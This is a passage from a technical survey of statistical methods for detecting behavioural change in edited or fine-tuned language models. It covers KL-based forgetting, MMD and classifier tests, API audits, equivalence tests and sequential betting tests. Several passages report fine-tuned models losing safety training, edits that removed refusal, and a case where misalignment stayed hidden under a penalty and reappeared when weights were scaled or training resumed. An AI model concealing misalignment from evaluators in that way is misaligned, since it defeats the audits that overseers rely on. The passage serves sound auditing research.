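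Many different answers can be correct, and some are closer than others to what the model already writes. Let $C$ be the set of correct answers and $p(C)$ the probability that the original model $p$ gives one of them. For any new distribution $q$ that always gives a correct answer,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\ln\frac{1}{p(C)}+\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid C)\big)$$

The first term is the divergence that any always-correct model must have. The second is zero if the new model keeps the original proportions among correct answers, as happens when you sample the original model and discard its mistakes. If the original is right a quarter of the time, the total divergence is then ln 4, or 1.4 nats. If the model is instead trained always to give one correct answer that it used to give 1 percent of the time, the total is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under certain conditions,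 that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward arrives at the closest solution the model can represent, even without a KL penalty.

They tested the link more thoroughly on a small image classifier. A curve based on forward KL accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, compared with 93 percent for reverse KL, 80 percent for total variation and 34 to 58 percent for measures of how far the weights had moved. Supervised training on labels with the lowest possible KL caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which suggests that the KL distance matters more than the training method. Total variation had been the better measure of flips in compressed models, but that comparison was on the same text, not on other tasks.

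For the language models, the curve accounted for 71 percent of the variation. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the rest to noise in their estimates, but some of it may be real differences between models with the same KL. They also measured forgetting as a fall in benchmark performance, so the result doesn't show that KL predicts a shift towards agreement or which abilities will decline.

In later experiments, Chen, Razin and colleagues (*Retaining by Doing*, 2025) confirmed that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but found that the link between KL and forgetting did not always hold. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also concludes that KL alone does not fully predict forgetting.

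Chen and colleagues then removed the KL penalty that trainers often add to reinforcement learning. For most models and tasks, this hardly changed the balance between learning and forgetting. The exception was Llama models trained to follow instructions. The result is compatible with that of Shenfeld and colleagues, who used no penalty either. If training on a model's own answers already keeps it close to the original, adding a penalty would make little difference.

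In other settings, the penalty failed to prevent serious losses. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that when a model learned several tasks in turn, the penalty slowed the learning of new tasks without reducing forgetting. In *CFA* (2026), a 2-billion-parameter model trained with the penalty on medical questions about images lost 36 percent of its score on the worst-affected benchmark. But a 4-billion-parameter model trained on puzzles with the same penalty did nearly as well as with the paper's own method, whose losses never exceeded about 9 percent. Reinforcement learning normally computes this penalty on replies to the new task's prompts, so the penalty protects other tasks only indirectly.

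### The same KL from different starting models

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, measured both KL and safety in the same fine-tuned models. They trained models to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned them on everyday instructions or school mathematics. For each kind of starting model, safety scores fell as KL grew, but larger models lost less safety at a given KL.

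They then compared ordinary safety training with their method, which gives extra weight to the model's worst replies. Both kinds of model started with similar safety scores. In 48 further fine-tuning runs on Mistral, most with a KL between 0.02 and 0.3 nats per token, the models trained with the new method stayed safer over the whole range. In another experiment, the ordinary model was safer when KL was very small and less safe when it was larger. A single KL limit therefore can't guarantee the same level of safety for both kinds of model.

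The rate of rare bad replies in the starting model may explain the difference. Suppose one model helps with 5 percent of harmful requests and another with 0.01 percent. Raising the rate to 50 percent requires a reverse KL of at least 0.8 nats per reply for the first model and 3.9 for the second. The first model can therefore become unsafe at a much lower KL, although both would look safe in a small test.

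Sabbaghi and colleagues derive a similar relation for the average reward. Among all models within a KL of $\rho$ from the starting model, the lowest average reward is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[r]-\sqrt{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(r)}$$

where $r$ is the reward for a reply from the starting model. A model whose replies vary less in quality therefore has less to lose. The formula needs the KL of whole replies, but Sabbaghi and colleagues used per-token values of 0.02 to 0.3 to choose their settings. For a 100-token reply, those correspond to totals of 2 to 30 nats. Their method worked well in the tests, but the formula doesn't guarantee that it will work for replies of that length.

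### A penalty during training and a score afterwards

These experiments support using KL as a penalty on prompts chosen to cover the behaviour at risk, but not treating a low KL on convenient prompts as evidence that nothing else changed. A penalty changes which solution training finds, and the researcher can check the result by testing the model on new questions. A score computed after training doesn't change the model, so it is useful as evidence only if its prompts would reveal the problem.

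Measuring KL on the same prompts used for the KL penalty weakens the evidence. Training has already pushed KL down on those prompts, so a low value is expected even if the model has changed elsewhere. An evaluator needs prompts that the penalty did not cover, and should also count how often the bad behaviour occurs.

Even a behavioural test can miss a change that a penalty has only suppressed. When Turner, Soligo and colleagues used a weaker penalty, some models gave no misaligned answers to the general questions but became misaligned when the researchers scaled up the fine-tuned weights. Models trained with a stronger penalty passed this check, but they too became generally misaligned once the researchers removed the penalty and continued training on the medical data, so the protection may not survive further fine-tuning.

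The generally misaligned models had about twice the KL of the narrowly misaligned ones on both general and medical questions, so comparing KL on either set would have ranked them correctly. It is less clear that a fixed KL limit would have caught the problem. A rise from no misaligned answers to 40 percent requires a forward KL of at least 0.51 nats per reply, but in a 200-token reply that is only 0.0026 nats per token. The minimum per token was also tiny for Qwen's free answers on TruthfulQA.

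## Tests for any change in a model's outputs

Someone has to choose a KL limit, and a poor choice can let a serious change through. A two-sample test instead checks whether two sets of outputs differ more than they would by chance if both came from the same model. Most such tests need only the outputs, so they can also be used by people who can't see a model's weights or probabilities.

### How a two-sample test works

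The test starts from the null hypothesis that both sets of outputs come from the same distribution. The evaluator chooses a statistic, a number that tends to be larger when the sets differ, and computes it from the data. The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least that large if the null hypothesis is true. If the p-value is below a level fixed beforehand, usually 0.05, the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis.

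A permutation test computes the p-value by shuffling the replies between the two models. Suppose four replies from the reference model have 11, 12, 14 and 15 words, and four from the edited model have 16, 18, 19 and 21. The averages differ by 5.5 words. If the edit changed nothing, every division of the eight replies into two groups of four is equally likely. There are 70 divisions, and only this one and the same one with the groups swapped give a difference of at least 5.5 words, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.029. With larger samples, the software tries about a thousand random divisions instead of all of them.

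*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the two errors a test can make. It can reject a true null hypothesis, which happens at most 5 percent of the time at the usual significance level, or fail to reject a false one. Power is the probability of rejecting a false null hypothesis, and it depends on the size of the change and of the sample. If an edit raises the share of "yes" answers from 50 to 55 percent, a test comparing the two shares has 11 percent power with 100 answers from each model and 61 percent with 1,000. Reaching 80 percent takes about 1,560 answers from each.

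McNemar's test, used in the TruthfulQA experiments, compares two models on one chosen outcome. The tests below can compare whole replies, and the evaluator doesn't have to name the kind of change in advance.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Averages of a single number, such as length, can miss most changes in a text. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, consider a whole class of functions and take the largest difference in averages that any of them produces. They call this the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). A kernel $k$, which scores how similar two outputs are, determines the class, and the squared MMD then has a simple form:

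$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}\,k(x,x')+\mathbb{E}\,k(y,y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y)$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are independent outputs from the reference model $P$, and $y$ and $y'$ are independent outputs from the edited model $Q$. The formula compares the similarity between outputs from the same model with the similarity between outputs from different models.

Suppose the kernel is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, and an edit raises the probability of answering "yes" to a yes-or-no question from 0.5 to 0.6. Two answers from the reference model match with probability 0.50, and two from the edited model match with probability 0.52. An answer from one model matches an answer from the other with probability 0.50. The squared MMD is therefore 0.50 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.02, which is twice the square of the 0.1 change in probability.

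The choice of kernel also determines whether the test can distinguish a consistent shift from random changes. In the earlier example with 1,000 questions, one edit raised every probability of "yes" by 5 points, and the other raised or lowered each by 5 points at random. If the kernel compares only answers to the same question, both edits have a squared MMD of 0.005 on every question, because squaring removes the sign. Their KL divergence is about the same. If the kernel ignores the question and compares all answers with one another, the first edit still gives 0.005, but the second gives almost zero.

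### Training a classifier to tell the models apart

Choosing a kernel requires some idea of which features matter. Lopez-Paz and Oquab use a classifier to find them. The evaluator labels each output with the model that wrote it, shuffles the outputs, trains a classifier on one part and tests it on the rest. If the two models are identical, the classifier can only guess, and its number of correct answers follows the same binomial distribution as the number of heads in fair coin tosses. A test accuracy well above 50 percent is evidence that the models differ.

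If the classifier's expected accuracy is $\tfrac12+\epsilon$ and the evaluator holds back $n$ outputs for testing, the power is approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{n}-z/2}{\sqrt{1/4-\epsilon^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $z$ is 1.645 for a 5 percent level. An accuracy of 55 percent gives a power of 26 percent with 100 held-out outputs and 94 percent with 1,000. There is a trade-off, because a more flexible classifier can find subtler differences but needs more training data, which leaves less for the test.

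Lopez-Paz and Oquab tested a small neural network on conference papers from five pairs of research fields. It detected the difference between the two fields in every trial, with 138 to 394 held-out papers. An evaluator can also see where the two sets differ by reading the examples the classifier was most confident about. But papers on neuroscience and deep learning differ far more than a model's replies before and after a mild edit. No classifier's expected accuracy can exceed 50 percent plus half the total variation distance between the two sets of replies, so a 5-point shift in "yes" answers limits it to 52.5 percent. Even the best possible classifier would need about 2,500 held-out answers to detect that shift with 80 percent power.

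### Testing a model's predictions

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared these approaches on images. They wanted to know whether the images a classifier receives in use still resemble its training data, which is the same statistical problem as comparing two models' outputs. They altered sets of handwritten digits and small photographs in ten ways, such as adding noise, rotating them or removing examples of one class. The alterations affected 10, 50 or 100 percent of the images, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 10,000 images.

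The best method used the predictions of an ordinary image classifier. For each of the ten classes, it compared the probabilities that the classifier gave to old and new images, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It reported a shift only if at least one of the ten tests had a p-value below 0.005, a Bonferroni correction for running multiple tests. The table shows the share of shifts that several methods detected.

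| Method | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities, tested one at a time | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Most probable class only | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Classifier trained to separate old from new | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| MMD on the raw images | 28% | 55% | not run |

Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that testing each dimension separately worked as well as testing all the dimensions together, even after correcting for the number of tests. The correction requires less extra data than one might expect. For a simple comparison of averages, running ten tests with the correction takes only about 70 percent more data than running just the one that matters.

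The table also suggests that probabilities are worth using where they are available, since using only the most probable class detected about a third fewer shifts at 1,000 images. Shifts that affected few images were harder to detect. With 1,000 images, the best method detected 84 percent of shifts that affected every image but 54 percent of those that affected a tenth of the images.

### Model Equality Testing

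Many companies run openly published language models and sell access through an API, which lets customers send prompts and receive replies. A company may compress or alter the model without telling customers, who see only the text. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) checks for such changes with a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test that compares replies to the same prompts.

Their kernel counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. If $P_i(v)$ is the share of the reference model's replies with token $v$ at position $i$, and $Q_i(v)$ is the other model's share, the squared MMD for a prompt works out as

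$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\sum_i\sum_v\left(P_i(v)-Q_i(v)\right)^2$$

The formula ignores how tokens combine. If one model wrote "yes yes" half the time and "no no" the other half, while another split evenly between "yes no" and "no yes", the result would be zero even though the models never gave the same reply. A kernel that requires whole replies to match would detect this difference. But when replies are long and samples are small, there may be no matches at all, so that kernel has little power in practice.

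Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts from Wikipedia in five languages and drew an average of ten 50-token replies per prompt from each model. The median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4 percent across several kinds of quantization and watermarking (hiding a statistical pattern in the text). Power was much lower for distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights.

Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples of code and tested it on the Wikipedia prompts. After one pass through the examples, the test already detected the change more than half the time. They conclude that it is hard to confine the effects of full fine-tuning to one kind of text, and mention that this may matter for model editing. Their result is good evidence against a literal claim that an edit changed "nothing else", but it doesn't show that the other changes were harmful.

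"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" (Gao, Liang and Guestrin) reports tests from summer 2024 of 31 commercial endpoints (a particular model at a particular company) for four Llama models. The outputs of eleven endpoints differed significantly from those of the published weights at both 16-bit and 32-bit precision. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One company's Llama-3 8B produced outputs about as far from the published version's as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, and the paper says the company did not see the results before publication.

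### Low power and false alarms

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found the same test much less reliable. For smaller quantized models, its power was below 20 percent and usually close to 5 percent, the rate at which it would flag an unchanged model. Its power was higher for two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, but fell to about 5 percent when only a fifth of the replies came from an 8-bit copy.

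Mixing is so effective because squared MMD is quadratic in the differences in probability. If a share $s$ of replies comes from a substitute, each difference is multiplied by $s$, and the squared MMD by $s^2$. Substituting a fifth of the replies therefore gives only 4 percent of the squared MMD that substituting all of them would give. Likewise, a weight edit that changes one reply in a hundred gives a ten-thousandth of the squared MMD it would give if it changed every reply.

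Classifiers did no better at separating four models from their 8-bit copies. Cai and colleagues trained four text classifiers on 10,000 replies from each version, and accuracy ranged from 48.7 to 51.7 percent. Similar classifiers had reached about 98 percent on replies from different models. With 2,000 replies in each test, chance moves the accuracy by a point or two, so the experiment can't exclude a true accuracy of 51 percent. It does show that no obvious stylistic feature distinguishes these copies from the originals.

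The test can also raise false alarms, because different serving software produces slightly different outputs from the same weights. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to commercial services with greedy decoding, and no reply exactly matched the one from their own copy of the model. This is a serious problem for customers who want to catch a dishonest company. People who check their own weight edits can mostly avoid it by running the original and edited models on the same software and hardware.

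### Tracking probabilities

Sampled text is a noisy record of the probabilities behind it. Some APIs return those probabilities, and Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use them in a very cheap test. They send the single letter "x" several times, request one token of output and record the log-probabilities of the top candidates, up to 20 of them. These vary slightly from one request to the next, so the test averages each token's log-probability over the requests. Its statistic is

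$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

where $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are token $i$'s averages in the two sets of requests. A permutation test supplies the p-value.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues made 290 variants of five models by fine-tuning, pruning and adding noise. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With ten requests per model, their test had an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Model Equality Testing. Hourly checks for a year would cost 14 cents instead of $146.

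The test could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example, although neither the example nor the type of change was related to the letter "x". Small adapters were harder to detect, probably because they change the model less. In one Qwen model, a single step with an adapter moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of full fine-tuning.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They could not confirm what had happened because two of the companies they contacted declined to give details and two did not reply. In one case, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which probably reflects a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. The method can't distinguish such a change from a new model.

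### Prompts where two tokens nearly tie

Only about a quarter of the endpoints that Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues could reach returned probabilities. For the others, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a test that needs only the output tokens. It uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely output.

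The test also uses temperature, a setting $T$ that divides the logits before the softmax. At a low temperature, the model nearly always picks the token with the highest logit, even if the difference is slight. If the choice is between two exactly tied tokens, each has a probability of 50 percent at any temperature. If an edit raises one logit by 0.01, that token's probability becomes 50.25 percent at $T=1$, and detecting the change would take more than 600,000 samples from each model. At $T=0.001$, the probability becomes 99.995 percent, and a few samples are enough. When one token's logit is clearly the highest, a low temperature instead hides small changes, because the model gives the same token before and after the edit.

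Exact ties are extremely rare in theory, but rounding and variation between runs make them fairly common, as Felicio also found in 16-bit arithmetic. B3IT looks for them by sending random short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that give more than one answer. It found at least one border input on 78 percent of the 131 commercial endpoints searched, using up to 2,000 prompts on each.

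The simplest version of the test raises an alarm when a token appears in one set of samples but not in the other. With two equally likely tokens and three new samples, all three will be the same token a quarter of the time, so this rule would give many false alarms. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues instead averaged the total variation between old and new samples over five prompts. With 50 old and three new samples per prompt, the AUC was 0.90 overall and 0.87 for a single fine-tuning step. Hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing at zero temperature reached an AUC of 0.88 at $67 a year.

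They then monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One company confirmed in its public change log that it had replaced a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a 14-billion-parameter one.

### An edited model is supposed to differ

These tests suit customers who expect exactly the same model as before. A weight edit is meant to change the model, so the null hypothesis that the outputs are unchanged is already false. With enough data, a sensitive test will reject it for almost any edit. Someone who has both sets of weights can usually see that the outputs differ by comparing the logits on one prompt. Rejection therefore doesn't show whether the edit did harm. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021) note in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* that statisticians have long criticised null hypotheses of exact equality for similar reasons.

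Rabanser and colleagues found two harmless differences. Their test detected a difference between the standard training and test images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The sixes in the training images lean slightly to the right, which has no practical effect. The test also distinguished between two halves of a set of photographs, one showing objects from the front and the other showing the same objects from behind, but the image classifier remained accurate on both. To check for harm, they suggest labelling the images that look most typical of the new data and measuring accuracy on those.

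The size of the statistic is only a rough guide to harm. In Gao and colleagues' audit, MMD accounted for 39 percent of the variation in the accuracy gap between two versions of a model on programming problems. Some pairs had a high MMD because both versions failed nearly every problem, but in different ways. Border inputs are an even weaker guide to harm, since a changed output after a random short string is little evidence of whether a model refuses requests or tells the truth.

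### Missing a small shift in one direction

A test designed to detect any kind of change can also miss a shift that a simpler test easily detects. For the directional edit to the 1,000 questions, suppose an evaluator draws ten answers to each question from each model. Counting "yes" answers almost certainly detects the edit, because the expected difference is about seven times its standard error. An MMD test that compares answers question by question has only about 30 percent power. It would need about 24 answers per question from each model to reach 80 percent, whereas counting needs fewer than two.

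The difference comes from the order of the arithmetic. The shift on each question is 0.05, but its estimate from ten answers per model has a standard error of 0.22. The count adds the 1,000 estimates first, so the shifts accumulate and most of the noise cancels. MMD squares the estimates before adding them, when each is still mostly noise, so the combined noise obscures the shift's small contribution.

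The general test, however, has about the same power against the unsystematic edit as against the systematic one, while the count would miss the unsystematic edit completely. The general test is a reasonable choice when nobody knows what to look for, but a poor one when the worry is a specific tendency, such as more agreement or fewer refusals.

### Why passing is not a certificate

Failing to reject the null hypothesis may mean only that the sample was too small. Cai and colleagues' smaller models passed most of the time even after quantization. To certify an edit, an evaluator would need a test that can show the edited model's output distribution is close to the original's. For large distributions, this takes far more data than detecting a difference.

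Valiant (2007), in *Testing Symmetric Properties of Distributions*, proved that nearly $n$ samples are necessary to decide whether two distributions over $n$ outcomes are closer than one distance or farther apart than a second, larger distance. Valiant and Valiant (2015), in *Estimating the Unseen*, give a method that does this with on the order of $n/\log n$ samples and show that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The table compares this with the number of samples needed to test exact equality, using results that Canonne and colleagues summarise. The last column sets $n$ to the size of a typical vocabulary and omits constant factors, so its values are useful only for comparing the tests.

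| Decision | Samples grow as | For 150,000 outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Identical or far apart, with the reference probabilities known | $\sqrt{n}$ | 390 |
| Identical or far apart, with samples from both | $n^{2/3}$ | 2,800 |
| Close or far apart | $n/\log n$ | 12,600 |

Repeated outcomes explain the difference. If the reference distribution is uniform over $n$ outcomes, two draws match with probability $1/n$. A distribution that is uniform over only half of those outcomes has a total variation distance of 0.5 from the reference, and its draws match twice as often. Matches start to appear after about $\sqrt{n}$ draws, so roughly that many are enough to detect that the distribution has changed.

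But another distribution could take 10 percent of the probability and spread it over a random 1 percent of the outcomes. Its draws also match about twice as often, although its total variation distance from the reference is only 0.1. Counting pairs can't distinguish this small change from the large one. Counting triples would, but that takes more draws, and other small and large changes produce the same rate of triples too. The proofs extend this idea to many higher numbers of repeats, which raises the number of draws needed almost to $n$.

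The problem is far worse for whole replies. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{258}$ possible 50-token replies, and dividing by the logarithm hardly reduces that number. These are worst-case results, and real replies are concentrated on a tiny fraction of the possible ones. Even so, an evaluator who sees only a few hundred replies can't conclude that two models' distributions are close just because a test found no difference.

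Someone who has both models' weights can avoid this limit, because the weights give the probability of any reply. The total variation between the distributions of replies to a prompt is

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\right)\right]$$

The quantity in brackets lies between 0 and 1, so the earlier margin of 4 percentage points for 1,000 prompts also holds for 1,000 replies from the reference model, no matter how many replies are possible. However, differences in wording alone will often make the total variation large for long replies.

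It is much easier to show that two models are close on one property of their replies, such as whether a reply is a refusal, than on their outputs as a whole. That property has only two outcomes, so a few thousand replies from each model can be enough to show that its rate differs by at most a few percentage points. However, the evaluator has to choose the property and decide how large a change is acceptable, while a test for any change requires neither.

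## Tests of a named behaviour against a stated tolerance

An evaluator who is worried about a particular behaviour, such as false claims, flattery or toxic language, can test for it directly. The evaluator scores replies from the original and edited models for that behaviour and checks whether its rate has changed by more than a set tolerance. For example, the test might check whether an edit has raised the share of answers containing a false claim by more than 2 percentage points. The evaluator has to choose the tolerance, the prompts and a scoring rule before running the test.

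Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, go part of the way towards such a test by comparing the meaning of replies instead of their exact words. They draw several replies to one prompt from each model and use an embedding model to turn each reply into a vector representing its meaning. They then measure how similar the reference model's replies are to one another and to the other model's replies. The test statistic is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between these two sets of similarities, and a permutation test gives the p-value.

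In a comparison of several models with GPT-4, only two, SmolLM and Llama-3.1, differed significantly from it. The other models' answers can't have had exactly the same distribution as GPT-4's, so the test probably used too few replies to detect the differences. The result also depends on the embedding model. With one, telling a language model to act as a doctor did not significantly change its answers to a healthcare question, but with three others, the same instruction gave p-values below 0.001. Like the other tests for any change, the method has no tolerance and doesn't show whether a change is harmful.

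### How many answers a test needs

Suppose the reference model makes a false claim in 20 percent of its answers, and the evaluator wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 22 percent with a one-sided test at the 5 percent level. If the two models answer separate sets of questions, the number of answers needed from each is

$$n=\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}=\frac{6.18\times 0.332}{0.02^2}\approx 5{,}100$$

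where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates. The constant 1.645 comes from the 5 percent level and 0.842 from the 80 percent power.

If both models answer the same questions, only the flips matter, as in McNemar's test. Let $p_d$ be the share of questions on which exactly one model makes a false claim. The power formula of Kübler and colleagues then gives

$$n=\frac{6.18\,p_d}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

If 5 percent of answers flip, with 3.5 percent becoming false and 1.5 percent becoming truthful, this comes to about 770.

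The saving is smaller when more answers flip. In the free-answer experiment with Qwen3.5-27B, 17 percent of answers flipped between truthful and false. At that rate, detecting a 2-point rise would take about 2,640 questions, more than three times as many as the experiment used. Kübler and colleagues point out that this is why there is no general answer to how many questions it takes to detect a given drop in accuracy. The formulas also assume independent questions, so ten rewordings of one question don't count as ten separate questions.

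### Showing that a change is small

A non-significant result may mean only that the sample was too small, so showing that a behaviour stayed nearly the same takes a different test. Lakens (2017) recommends the two one-sided tests procedure in *Equivalence Tests*. The evaluator sets a tolerance $m$ and tests two null hypotheses, that the behaviour's rate rose by at least $m$ and that it fell by at least $m$. Rejecting both at the 5 percent level is evidence that any change is smaller than $m$. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that this is equivalent to checking that the 90 percent confidence interval for the change lies entirely between $-m$ and $m$.

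Neither Yi nor Gemma had a significant drop in its forced-choice TruthfulQA score after the edits that removed refusal. The published p-values imply about 30 flips for Yi and 17 for Gemma, which give 90 percent confidence intervals for the change in score of roughly −2.2 to +0.1 points for Yi and −1.5 to +0.2 points for Gemma. With a tolerance of 2 points, Gemma would pass, but the result for Yi would be inconclusive because the edit could have lowered its score by more than 2 points.

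A change can also be statistically significant and still lie within the tolerance. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* notes that a test for a difference and a test for equivalence can both succeed on the same data. *NOLLI* (2026) compares models on puzzles in English and Korean. McNemar's tests found a significant difference between the languages for four models, but it was at most 4.8 points, within the tolerance of 10.

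If only a rise would be harmful, the evaluator needs only one of the two tests. With flips on 5 percent of questions and no real change in the rate, about 770 questions give an 80 percent chance of ruling out a 2-point rise. Ruling out a 2-point change in both directions takes about 1,070. If the rate has really risen by 1 point, ruling out a 2-point rise takes about 3,100 questions, because the true rise is then only 1 point below the limit.

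Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, tabulates how many questions are needed to show that a compressed model's accuracy is within a given distance of the original's. The tables are meant to cover changes in both directions but use the formula for a single one-sided test. The listed sample sizes therefore give about 60 percent power instead of the stated 80 percent, and should be about 39 percent larger. For example, showing that a typical compressed model's accuracy on MMLU is within 2 points of the original's takes about 3,000 questions, not 2,164.

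Singh also collected 1,707 public comparisons between a compressed model and its original on one task. In the newer group, one company's compressed Llama 3.1 models, 17 percent of comparisons were precise enough to show that accuracy had changed by less than 2 points, and 6 percent showed a significant difference. About 78 percent showed neither. Singh then examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original. The claims may well be true, but none stated a tolerance in advance that readers could check them against.

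The right tolerance depends on the consequences of a change. Tomek and colleagues give the example of drug trials, where two versions of a drug count as equivalent if the 90 percent interval for the ratio of their average measurements lies between 0.80 and 1.25. Language models have no such convention. A 2-point rise in minor factual errors may be acceptable, but a rise of 0.1 points in dangerous medical advice may not be. To show with 95 percent confidence that a behaviour occurs in fewer than 0.1 percent of replies, an evaluator needs about 3,000 replies with no cases of it.

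### Testing by betting

These calculations fix the number of questions in advance. An evaluator who checks the p-value after every answer and stops when it falls below 0.05 will get far too many false alarms. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, ran such repeated tests on streams of scores in which nothing had changed, and 75 percent of the streams triggered a false alarm.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, present a test that allows the evaluator to check the result after every answer. The evaluator starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets that the two models' scores differ. Each prompt is one round of betting:

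1. Both models reply, and a scoring function gives each reply a score between 0 and 1. Call the reference model's score $b$ and the edited model's score $b'$.
2. A small neural network $\phi$, trained only on earlier rounds, converts each score into a number between $-q$ and $q$, where $q$ is less than 1/2. Its training favours high numbers for scores typical of the reference model and low numbers for scores typical of the edited one.
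3. The evaluator multiplies the wealth by

$$S=\frac{1+\phi(b)-\phi(b')}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

4. If the wealth has reached $1/\alpha$, the evaluator stops and reports a change. For a false-alarm rate of $\alpha=0.05$, this threshold is 20. Otherwise, the network trains on the new scores too, and the next round begins.

Richter and colleagues define the distance between the two models' scores as the largest average of $\phi(b)-\phi(b')$ that any permitted network can achieve. If that distance is at most the tolerance $\varepsilon$, the numerator averages at most $1+\varepsilon$, which is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. The wealth therefore can't grow on average, whichever permitted network places the bets. This holds only because each bet is fixed before the network receives the new scores.

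Ville's inequality then limits the false-alarm rate to 5 percent. Suppose the evaluator stops as soon as the wealth reaches 20. No bet has an expected gain, so the average final wealth is at most 1. Wealth can't be negative, so if more than 5 percent of tests ended with a wealth of 20, the average would exceed 20 × 0.05 = 1. The limit applies to the chance of ever reaching 20, so the evaluator can stop at any point or add more prompts without exceeding it.

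For example, each of Qwen's free answers can be scored 1 if it contains a false claim and 0 otherwise. Suppose $q=0.2$ and the evaluator always bets that the edited model makes more false claims. With no tolerance, the wealth grows by a factor of 1.4 when only the edited model's answer is false, shrinks by a factor of 0.6 when only the reference model's is, and otherwise stays the same. At the rates in that experiment (115 and 20 out of 790), it would typically reach 20 after about 80 questions. With a tolerance of 2 percentage points ($\varepsilon=0.4\times0.02=0.008$), it would take about 110.

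Changes only slightly above the tolerance are much harder to detect. Richter and colleagues prove that the test eventually detects any change beyond the tolerance, but only if the logarithm of the wealth grows on average. Suppose 3.75 percent of answers become false and 1.25 percent become truthful, a net rise of 2.5 points in false answers. With the same bets and a 2-point tolerance, the wealth would shrink. Setting a limit of $q=0.05$ on the bets would prevent this, but the test would then typically need about 12,000 questions, roughly as many as a test with a fixed sample size.

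This test can show that a change exceeds the tolerance, but wealth that stays below 20 doesn't show that the change is smaller. To show that, the evaluator has to bet against the hypothesis that the change is too large. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) extends equivalence tests to data that arrive one observation at a time. In a simple version for false claims, the evaluator multiplies the wealth by $1+\lambda(m-d)$ after each question, where $\lambda$ is the bet size, $m$ is the tolerance, and $d$ is 1 if the answer became false, −1 if it became truthful and 0 otherwise. If the true rise is at least $m$, this factor averages at most 1. With flips on 5 percent of questions, no net change in the rate of false answers, a tolerance of 2 points and $\lambda=0.4$, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 800 questions.

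### Experiments on toxicity and translation

Richter and colleagues first tested for changes in toxicity, using a public set of prompts and software that estimates what share of readers would find a reply toxic. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B on unsafe replies and saved ten versions of each during training. With the tolerance set to zero and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected a change in even the least altered versions of Llama in almost 80 percent of 48 repetitions. It needed fewer prompts for the more altered versions.

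They also compared each original model with itself, using up to 4,000 prompts, and the false alarm rate stayed below 5 percent. With only 24 repetitions per model, a single false alarm is a rate of 4.2 percent, so the proof is better evidence for the 5 percent limit than this experiment is.

They then fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary tasks, such as classification and question rewriting, which also raised its average toxicity. They set the tolerance at 0.0038, the distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings. With this tolerance and up to 4,000 prompts, the test detected all five fine-tuned versions in every repetition. The version trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences was the most toxic of the five, and more toxic than a version of Llama trained to refuse less.

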